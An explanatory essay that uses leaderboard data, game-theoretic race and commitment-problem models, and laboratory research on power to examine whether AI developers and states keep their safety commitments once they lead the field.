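# Whether AI safety commitments last once a developer or a state takes the lead

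## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published safety frameworks, which set out promises about how they will limit the dangers of those systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They describe these frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments make comparable promises to each other and to their own citizens. The question is whether such promises last once the company or state that made them is ahead of its rivals.

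An actor that is behind gives up little at the time by making a safety promise. A company with no model that could help someone build a biological weapon gives up nothing by promising to guard such a model well, and a company in third place gives up nothing by promising to slow down if it ever gets far ahead. The benefits can start at once, while any sacrifice comes later, if at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice they associated with the company, and that rivals took an interest in the practice after a few candidates told them so. A clean record from an actor that has never led is therefore weak evidence about what it will do in the lead, because it has not yet had to keep the promises that are hardest to keep.

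Economists and political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. The promiser will later gain by breaking the promise and nobody can stop it, so others do not believe the promise, or the promiser does not keep it. But taking the lead could also make a safety promise easier to keep. A company with rivals close behind may think it has no time for caution, whereas a company a year ahead has plenty of time.

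### Terms

The frontrunner is the developer or state with the most capable AI systems at a given time, however narrow its lead. OpenAI was the frontrunner for most of the year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. An underdog is a competitor that is behind but may catch up. Anthropic was an underdog that year and caught up in February 2024.

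The lead is the time a rival would need to match what the frontrunner can do now. If a rival needs four months to build a model as good as the frontrunner's present one, the lead is four months, even though the frontrunner will have a better model by then. A frontrunner spends its lead when it uses that time for safety work instead of making its models more capable. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

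A safety commitment is a public statement that an actor will do or refrain from doing something specific to limit the risks of AI. Anthropic's promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months qualifies, since anyone can check whether the reports appear on schedule. Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely hardly qualifies, because no outsider can tell whether the company has come to believe this.

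A unilateral commitment applies whatever rivals do. In 2026, for example, Anthropic committed to bringing in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. A competitor-contingent commitment applies only if rivals are in a stated position or behave in a stated way. Williams and Freund explain that under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, the company will adopt certain stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A lead can therefore trigger this duty, whereas the usual worry is that a lead will weaken commitments. The clause also gives the company a reason to doubt that its lead is clear, so the size of a lead matters as well as who holds it.

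### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic leads narrowly. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models from all the major developers, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, with a score of 65, on its results page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The score combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came within three points when it took second place on 17 November. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third a day later, with 61.

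The ranking had changed several times that autumn. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Google's model first the next day, and within three weeks three newer models had passed it. The leader also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on robotics and long scientific tasks, and Neon is level with Fable 5.2 on coding.

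Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models took the top spot between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The leading company changed less often, since OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led back to back, keeping OpenAI in front for 194 days until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. Epoch also counts a new leader whenever the top score rises, even if the increase is well within the margin of error. In its June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Epoch separately estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 0.29-point gap between the two models equals about a week of progress.

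The gaps between states are longer, and the order has been stable. In a comparison by Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models in its data are Chinese. These figures measure how long ago the leaders had the capabilities that the followers have now. They equal the lead as defined above only if the followers take as long to reach the leaders' current level as the leaders did.

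All these rankings are based mainly on models that developers have released or shown to testers. Developers also use models internally that outsiders have not seen, and the rankings could be different if those were included.

### Four explanations for a dropped promise

Suppose a developer promises independent testing of every new model, takes the lead a year later, and then releases a model without the tests. Its leaders' values may have changed because success persuaded them that outside testers have little to teach them. They may value safety as much as before but have different incentives, because each week of delay now costs far more revenue. The executives who made the promise may have left, and growth may have brought in new ones. Or the change may have nothing to do with taking the lead, because testing became so slow and expensive that the company would have dropped it even in third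 place.

From outside, on the day of the release, all four look the same. They part ways in what else they lead one to expect.

| Explanation | The leader | Those behind | If the leader falls back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed values | Drops even promises that are still cheap to keep; the same people now argue differently | Keep theirs under similar costs | The new attitude lingers, at least for a while |
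| Changed incentives | Drops what has become costly and keeps what still pays | Drop whatever slows their catching up; would act like the leader once in front | Conduct shifts back when the payoffs do |
| Changed people | Drops promises after a turnover of executives, directors or owners | Drop theirs after a similar turnover, at any rank | Nothing changes until the people do |
| Dropped at any rank | Drops the promise when it first becomes expensive | Drop theirs as often, once they face the same expense | Nothing changes |

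The promises that are easiest to keep are the best evidence of why a frontrunner breaks its commitments. If it stops publishing a report that takes two weeks of staff time and reveals nothing to rivals, a change in its values or people is a better explanation than a change in its incentives. If it abandons only the promises that would have delayed a major release, changed incentives are a sufficient explanation, as is the view that any company would have done the same.

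A company's stated reasons help less in telling whether incentives or changed values led it to revise a commitment. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified its 2026 revision of the RSP by saying it would fall behind if it slowed down for safeguards while others did not. That may well be the true reason, and the two commentators think the problem is real. But a company whose values had shifted would also have good reason to say this, and might believe it.

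The causes also contribute to one another. A lead raises a company's value, which draws in investors, who may want directors who think as they do. A change in incentives can thus lead to a change in directors. In such a case, it makes more sense to ask which step came first, and whether the later ones would have happened without it, than to look for a single cause.

### Power, rank and lead

Much of the available evidence comes from outside AI, such as from psychology experiments and sports tournaments, and it concerns three different things, which are power, rank and lead. Psychologists use "power" to mean control over resources that others value and cannot easily get elsewhere. Many experiments give participants only a feeling of power, for instance by asking them to recall a time when they had authority over someone. Rank is a position in an order. A golfer who is one stroke ahead ranks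 first but has no control over anyone. A lead in an AI race is the length of time by which one developer or state is ahead of the others.

In late 2026 Anthropic ranks first and, on public evidence, has a short lead. Its power over customers looks modest, because those who dislike its terms can switch to a competitor. Gemini 4 Neon scores four points lower than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' tests, but costs $6.44 per task rather than $26.54. The United States leads China by months and restricts exports of the advanced chips that developers need, which is power in the psychologists' sense. Findings about power may therefore apply more to the United States than to Anthropic, and findings about players narrowly ahead in a contest more to Anthropic.

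Applying findings about individuals to organisations requires a further step. If an experiment finds that people who feel powerful keep fewer promises, the result bears on a company only if being in the lead makes someone there feel powerful. A chief executive with a rival close behind may feel threatened instead. The person who feels powerful must also make the decision, or enough of those who decide together must have changed in the same direction. Approval procedures can limit the effect of one person's feelings. Under the current RSP, if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that already exists, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. A company whose founder controls the votes has fewer such limits.

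The effect must also last. A laboratory session takes about an hour, but rewriting a safety policy takes months of drafts and meetings, and a temporary state of mind would fade in that time. The stakes differ too, since a volunteer who breaks a promise over a few dollars doesn't risk a lawsuit or staff resignations. With governments, there are even more steps between a state of mind and a policy, because ministries, legislatures and courts all influence the outcome and an election can replace the people involved partway through.

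### The comparison a good test needs

The natural test follows one actor across the moment it takes the lead and sets it beside actors that did not take the lead in the same period. Let A be the share of its commitments falling due that the new frontrunner kept, and B the same share for a rival that stayed behind. Then

effect of taking the lead = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

An invented example shows why the second bracket is needed. Suppose the frontrunner kept 90% of its commitments before it took the lead and 60% afterwards, while the rival's rate fell from 90% to 70%. The frontrunner's rate fell by 30 percentage points, but the rival's fell by 20 without any change of rank, so only 10 points can be attributed to the lead. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount if neither had taken the lead.

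It is hard to count how many commitments lasted. A promise should not count as kept if the situation it covers never arose. A developer or state can also withdraw or rewrite a promise before that situation arises, which is different from breaking it but may matter as much. It can also avoid officially acknowledging that the situation has arisen. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause.

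Other things change while an actor takes the lead. Over time, people learn that some of the safeguards they promised do not work. Politics also changes. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the new RSP, wrote that sufficient regulation was not looking likely, and that prospect affects every developer, whether or not it leads. Comparing leaders with other actors cancels out influences that affect them all about equally. It does not cancel out the effects of growth and investors, because a company that takes the lead tends to grow faster and raise more money than one that does not, and either could strain a promise even without the lead.

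Many AI safety commitments take effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability, and the leading developer reaches it first. For a while, the leader alone bears the burden of its commitments, while its rivals appear to be keeping theirs because they have not yet been tested. It is fairer to compare what each company did when its own models reached the threshold than to compare all the companies on the same date.

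The leader also influences its rivals. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, both brackets fall and the subtraction hides an effect the leader caused. Amodei claims that a leading company can raise its rivals' standards by example and competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The subtraction would hide that effect too. He thinks a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

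A broken commitment may also be the cause of a lead, since a developer that quietly cuts its safety work may get ahead by doing so. Dates can settle which came first when they are public, but internal decisions to reduce safety work seldom are, and a developer may change its published policy long after its conduct has changed.

Finally, there are few cases. Only a handful of companies have led since 2023, and a seven-week lead is shorter than the time most organisations need to rewrite a policy, so the many changes of leader add less evidence than one might expect. Contests among golfers or fund managers provide thousands of changes of rank with exact dates and outcomes, but they aren't about AI safety commitments.

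## Formal models of racing and of promises made before power shifts

Few AI developers have led the field, so much of the reasoning about whether a frontrunner would keep its promises comes from formal models. The modeller writes down what each actor wants and can do, then works out what it would choose. In these models, the actors' values and leaders stay the same throughout, so if a promise fails, changed incentives are enough to explain why.

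### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

The classic account of the commitment problem is Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist explanations for war*. Fearon asked why states fight when some peaceful settlement must be better for both sides, since war destroys things they both want. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's settlement.

In his model, states A and B divide something worth 1 per period, such as a territory. Each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war, after which the winner decides the division for good. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and rises to p₂ from the next period on. Both sides value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, and war costs B an amount c. Once A is stronger, it will demand p₂ + c(1 − δ), the largest share B would concede rather than fight. B sees this coming and attacks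 at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose, for illustration, that A's chance of winning is 50% now and 80% later, δ is 0.9, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1. Holding the whole territory forever is worth 10. If B fights now, it expects half of that minus 1, or 4. If it waits, it can get at most the whole territory this period and a tenth of it in every later one, which is worth 1.9. B therefore fights, even though a permanent even split would give each side 5 and war gives each only 4. A would sign a treaty for an even split, but B knows that A could demand 90% once it is stronger.

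Fearon stresses that motives never change in this model and that each state understands the other's perfectly. His example is Russia before 1914, whose leaders might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. Once Russia was stronger, though, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy, and Fearon thinks Russia would have drifted into one whatever its leaders originally wanted.

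Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and, in other scholars' models, coups and long civil wars. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising side and its opponent could each secure by force, and V the total value at stake. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

In the model, peace breaks down when the rising side's power grows by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize and both sides are very patient, a jump of just over 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough. When the shift is large and rapid, Powell writes, the side that was once weak is "certain to want to renege". When it is small, the rising side can still offer enough to keep the peace.

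### A promise to slow down later

An AI developer could be in the same position as state A. While it is behind, it might promise to spend half of its lead on safety work if it ever gets a year ahead. Once it is that far ahead, it already has whatever it gained from the promise, and no court will make it slow down.

The strength of the temptation to break a promise depends on the size of the power shift. When the lead changes every few weeks, as it did in Epoch AI's data between 2024 and 2026, no developer gains much new freedom to break its promises. A developer with a growing lead, whose systems had begun to automate its own research, would be much closer to Powell's condition.

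Concern for reputation helps sustain a promise only if the promiser expects to need its reputation later. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings do not make them trustworthy, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. A developer that expects to win for good has less reason to protect its reputation than one that expects rivals to overtake it within two months.

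The analogy with war is imperfect because a strong state that demands more territory gains what the other side loses, whereas a developer that skips safety work also raises the risk of a disaster that would harm the developer itself. The developer may therefore slow down even if it has promised nothing, so the commitment problem applies only to whatever delay it promised beyond what it would choose anyway. Models of AI races largely concern how long a developer would choose to delay without a promise.

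States and companies also have different options when they distrust a rival's promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that there is a significant risk that one will attack before a rival develops superintelligent AI. A company cannot attack its rival, but it can race harder.

Fearon mentions that the rising state could address this problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. An AI developer could give an outside body the means to stop it, or share its technology so that no developer gains a lead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan adds that real releases are late and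 incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

### The size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race that several later models extend. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice of safety level.

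If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses

s = Δ/e,

where Δ is its capability advantage over the second team, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The second team's temptation sets this level. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, whereas losing is worth (1 − e)s, so overtaking doesn't pay as long as s is at most Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5, an advantage of 0.2 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. An advantage of 0.5 lets it be completely safe.

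In this model, a team that is far ahead keeps its promise to be careful because it wants to be careful anyway, but a team with a narrow lead breaks its promise. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

### When the underdog cuts corners

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), either side can cause the disaster. Two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology, and each has one of three levels of knowledge about it. In every period, a state may deploy a version of the technology or wait, and a state below the top level has a fixed chance of learning more. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if the state doesn't yet know enough to deploy it safely. A state at the top level can deploy without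 danger. The payoff is −1 for both sides if there is a disaster, −e for the loser, where e is again the enmity between them, and 0 for the winner.

The underdog's behavior depends on enmity and on how far behind it is. If enmity is moderate, or the underdog is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. If enmity is high and the underdog is fairly capable, it deploys before it understands the technology, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. The authors compare an underdog that deploys early to a runner who is some way behind and can win only by cutting a corner, and they add that it may push the leader into taking greater risks.

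The two models therefore disagree about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow gap is always the most dangerous, because a team too far behind to win can do no harm. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the underdog can do harm while behind, and each side can wait and learn, so a narrow gap is sometimes safer than a wide one. If Stafford and colleagues are right about bitter rivalries, the underdog's promises are most at risk there. A frontrunner that dropped its promises might be responding to a reckless competitor as well as to its own lead.

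Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead of the other. When the most powerful version available to a state carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states can hold off on deploying while the gap lasts. When researchers bring that risk below about 17%, both deploy at once, and the total risk can rise. A frontrunner may therefore break a promise to withhold a system because its safety work has succeeded.

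### Knowing how far ahead one is

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each team knows both.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small performance advantage brings victory.

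An earlier version of their work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the details. If k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' scores, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]),

where m measures decisiveness. An advantage of 0.1 wins 65% of the time when m is 6 and 88% of the time when m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which m is infinite and any advantage wins. For an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when m is above 6. The argument for secrecy thus rests on the assumption that the better performer almost always wins.

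The same draft relaxes the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Risk rises the more the loser's precautions matter, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions and partly because each side relies on the other to be careful. A frontrunner that keeps all its promises therefore reduces the danger less than it would if it were the only source of it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a stronger case for openness. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment and watch each other do it. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they cannot use what they know to respond to a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at its own steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the better firm's capabilities are ahead of it. If firms can hide new capabilities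 until they deploy them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. This suggests that a promise to slow down is more likely to last if the companies that make it disclose what their internal models can do.

### A frontrunner that pauses by choice

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a frontrunner also uses its lead to wait for safety research without having promised to. It races until it is a certain distance ahead of the research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The underdog races the whole time. Fudenberg and Koh call this pattern "pacing". Under it, two firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as the research does.

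Alternatively, both firms could race for ever. Only racing can last when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh do not model promises, but a public commitment could help most at intermediate risk, because there it would only have to persuade each firm that the other will pace too. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain.

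In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so. The winner takes a very large prize and later arrivals get little, so a firm that holds back gives up nearly everything and still suffers if someone else causes the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning while they pause. Whether danger makes a frontrunner cautious therefore depends a good deal on how much is left for whoever comes second.

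### More firms, and restraint by one of them

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

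A firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it should expect to lose, but it races anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm "may as well participate and hope" to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers risk when there are few competitors, because richer firms can afford more safety, but raises risk once the number of firms passes the critical level. A frontrunner's growing revenue might therefore help it keep its promises in a market of two or three firms but make that harder in a crowded one.

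Armstrong and colleagues mostly agree that more teams mean more danger. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formula for races where every team's capability is public gives a 42% risk with two teams and 67% with five. But they found that extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. In the Chicago model, adding firms has no such benefit, because the firms share a fixed pool of resources and more competition shifts the pool towards speed.

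According to the Harris School, if one company in the Chicago model can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. But in Gan's model, if one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, though they could respond differently if the prize were different. Gan's three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

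Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers as a worked example. Gan then sets the strength of the rivalry so that racing labs put half their computing power into research, as the scenario requires. The model therefore cannot show how strong rivalry between labs is, but it does show how little one lab's restraint might achieve if rivalry is that strong. Both models also assume that the lab will keep its commitment, which the commitment problem puts in doubt.

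### One set of values, three behaviours

An invented example shows how much a leader's conduct can vary while its values stay fixed. Winning safely is worth 100 to the leader, a rival's safe win is worth 40, and a disaster is worth 0. If the leader deploys at once, the risk of disaster is 20%. Each month of safety work lowers that risk by 2.5 percentage points until it reaches 5% after six months, where it stays. The rival does no safety work. Each month of delay reduces the leader's payoff by 1, and the leader wins if its delay is no longer than its lead.

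For a delay of d months, up to six and within the lead, the leader's expected payoff is

100 × (0.80 + 0.025d) − d = 80 + 1.5d.

Every useful month adds 1.5, so the leader should delay for as long as the work helps and the lead lasts. In the third row of the table, the leader is overconfident. It believes the risk starts at only 4% and falls to 1% after six months.

| Situation | Delay chosen | Payoff the leader expects | Payoff it expects from the alternative | Actual risk of disaster |
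| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-month lead, risk seen correctly | 6 months | 89 | 80 for deploying at once | 5% |
| Two-month lead, risk seen correctly | 2 months | 83 | 80 for deploying at once | 15% |
| Eight-month lead, overconfident | None | 96 | 93 for delaying six months | 20% |

Suppose the leader had promised, while it was still behind, to delay six months whatever its rivals did. With an eight-month lead, it would willingly keep the promise. With a two-month lead, keeping it would mean losing to a rival that takes no precautions, an outcome worth 0.8 × 40 − 6 = 26 to the leader, compared with 83 for delaying two months. Only a penalty of more than 57 would make it keep the promise. A commitment that applies only when the developer is clearly ahead, like the one in Anthropic's current policy, avoids this problem because it requires delay only when the developer can delay without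 losing its lead.

The leader would break its promise even if it valued a rival's safe win as highly as its own, at 100. With a two-month lead, a six-month delay would still be worth only 74, because the rival skips the safety work. If the rival also brought its risk down to 5%, the same delay would be worth 89 and the leader would take it. So a leader that cares only about the outcome for the world still has a reason to stay in front as long as it believes its competitors are careless, a belief that also strongly favors its own interests.

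The overconfident leader takes the greatest risk, even though it has the longest lead and the same values as the others. A month of delay is worthwhile only if the leader thinks it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. A leader that thought the danger was half its real size would expect the risk to fall by 1.25 points a month, so it would still delay the full six months. It stops delaying only when it puts the initial risk below 8%, less than half the true figure. Optimism therefore does no harm in this example until it passes that threshold, when it cancels the whole benefit of a long lead. This matters because psychologists have some laboratory evidence that feeling powerful makes people more optimistic.

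To an outsider, this leader would look much like one whose values had changed, since the same people would now be arguing that the safety work was unnecessary. But a convincing demonstration that the risk really was 20% should lead an overconfident leader to restore the six-month delay, while it would have much less effect on one that had stopped caring.

### What the models leave out

The models in Stafford and colleagues and in Fudenberg and Koh, like the worked example, have only two competitors. With more than two, an agreement can change the leader's effective lead. Suppose one rival is two months behind and another is eight months behind. If the nearer rival agrees to pause whenever the leader does, and keeps its word, the leader can act as if it were eight months ahead and delay for six months. A promise that depends on what rivals do could then provide more safety than a unilateral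 one, if the two companies could check on each other.

Leads are also uncertain. Suppose the leader has to fix its delay in advance without knowing whether its lead is two months or eight. A two-month delay is worth 83 either way. A six-month delay is worth 89 if the lead is long and 26 if it is short, so the leader has to be more than 90% sure of the long lead to choose six months. A leader that could watch its rival approach and end the delay in time would need less certainty. But most developers can see only what their rivals have released, and a developer that reads that evidence cautiously will usually choose the shorter delay.

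The largest omission is any change in the leader's aims. Suppose each month of delay reduced the leader's payoff by 3 instead of 1. Even with an eight-month lead and a correct view of the risk, it would deploy at once, for a payoff of 80 rather than 77. This loss might have grown because investors demanded revenue sooner, or because the chief executive had come to enjoy being first. The equation gives the same answer in both cases, so evidence about which is more common has to come from studies of people.

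## Laboratory experiments on what power does to people

Observing real leaders cannot settle whether having power changes a person's values. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, point out that people who are already corrupt may be more likely to seek power, in which case misconduct by leaders would not show that power caused it. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving power to volunteers at random. If those who receive it behave worse than the others, their earlier character cannot be the reason.

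### The approach-inhibition theory

Much of this research draws on a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. Their definition of power includes both control over resources and the ability to punish. According to Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, they distinguished power from status (the respect that others grant), authority (which comes with an official role) and dominance (behaviour aimed at gaining power). A company whose model tops a ranking gains status the same day, but it gains power in this sense only as customers or governments come to depend on it.

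In Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's theory, people with power have money, freedom and other people's help within reach, and few people can punish them, while people without power depend on others and have to watch for threats. They argue that rewards and freedom activate an approach system, which drives a person towards their goals, while threats and constraints activate an inhibition system, which makes the person stop and check. *Avoidant authority*, a study of power and uncertain decisions, explains that the inhibition system becomes active when something is both attractive and threatening. A person who notices little threat has no such conflict and simply acts.

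The theory therefore predicts that powerful people will be in better moods, pay more attention to rewards, judge faster, deliberate less, and restrain themselves less. For example, a powerful executive deciding whether to release a model before a promised test is complete would think more about the launch and less about a possible accident, even if they valued safety as much as ever. If only their attention has changed, a vivid reminder of the danger might be enough to change the decision.

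Keltner and his colleagues also made three predictions that bear on promises. They expected powerful people to break social rules more often and to treat others more as means to their own ends, but also to behave more consistently across situations. A leader who fits this description might keep a promise they had always believed in and drop one they had made to please somebody.

### How large the effects are

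*The approach-inhibition theory of power*, by Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), is the largest test of the theory. It pooled 1,712 effect sizes, which measure how strongly two things are related, from 813 samples with 269,534 participants in all. The results supported the theory. Power was more strongly related to approach than to inhibition, and its link to behaviour ran mostly through people's emotions.

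Evidence can support the theory even if the effects are small. In *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) pooled 261 effect sizes and separated the power people felt from the power their position gave them. They define approach behaviour as anything that pursues rewards and opportunities, from speaking up at work to cheating. Inhibited behaviour includes silence, withdrawal and attention to other people's needs.

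| Relationship | Effect sizes | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt power and approach behaviour | 154 | 0.19 |
| Power of position and approach behaviour | 39 | 0.09 |
| Felt power and inhibited behaviour | 63 | −0.13 |
| Power of position and inhibited behaviour | 5 | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people, and one of 0.09 for less than 1%. In the few results available, people in powerful positions were slightly more inhibited than others, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The correlation between how powerful people felt and the power of their position was only 0.39, so many people in high positions do not feel particularly powerful.

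Four-fifths of Wei and Jiao's results on approach behaviour concern people's sense of their own power. Such results often don't show which causes which, since a bold person may feel influential because boldness works. Results on formal position have a similar problem, because companies may promote bold people. The correlation between power and approach behaviour also varied widely. Wei and Jiao estimate that its true value lies between −0.14 and 0.51 in 80% of settings, so in some settings powerful people hold back more than others do.

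### Power priming and demand effects

Experimenters can test whether power changes people by assigning it at random, but they have mostly assigned only the feeling of power. The usual method is power priming, in which the experimenter asks some participants to write about a time they had power over someone, and others to write about a time someone had power over them or about what they did the day before. The memory is supposed to put people in a powerful or powerless frame of mind that carries over to the next task. In other versions, participants play a manager or a subordinate, or imagine being one. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments on power in which 54% of the manipulations were primes.

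Participants can often guess what the experimenter expects to find. Someone who has just written about being in charge and is then asked about risk may infer that powerful people are supposed to be daring, and answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Many experimenters make it worse by checking that the prime worked, asking participants how powerful they feel, before they measure anything else.

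Khademi and colleagues measured how easily participants could guess the hypothesis of such a study, which was that power increases risk-taking. They compared priming with giving people some real control, by having one participant divide five lottery tickets among five others. Only 7% of participants identified the hypothesis when they had neither a prime nor a question about feeling powerful. About a third did when they had one of the two, and 46% did when they had both. These figures are upper limits, because participants chose from a list of 18 options and earned a small bonus for the right one. When the researchers simply asked what the study was about, the proportion who knew ranged from 0.5% to 12%.

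Participants who guess a study's hypothesis may not act on it. Khademi and colleagues found no significant sign that methods whose purpose was easier to guess produced larger effects, and participants who guessed correctly described themselves as slightly less willing to take risks than others did. The researchers still advise against primes, since nobody can predict when participants will act on their guesses. Other kinds of primes do seem to influence behavior. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) pooled the experiments and found a moderate effect. But even if remembering a time when they had power changes how people act, actually having power may affect them differently.

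### Risk-taking

In *Power, optimism, and risk taking* (2006), Anderson and Galinsky reported five studies in which people who felt powerful saw less danger and took more risks, such as being more willing to have unprotected sex and revealing more of their interests in a negotiation. Anderson and Galinsky attributed the risk-taking to optimism. If they are right, power could turn a careful frontrunner into the overconfident leader in the worked example above, who skips the safety work. But Khademi and colleagues point out that the studies used self-reports or hypothetical choices, in which participants lose nothing by giving a bold answer.

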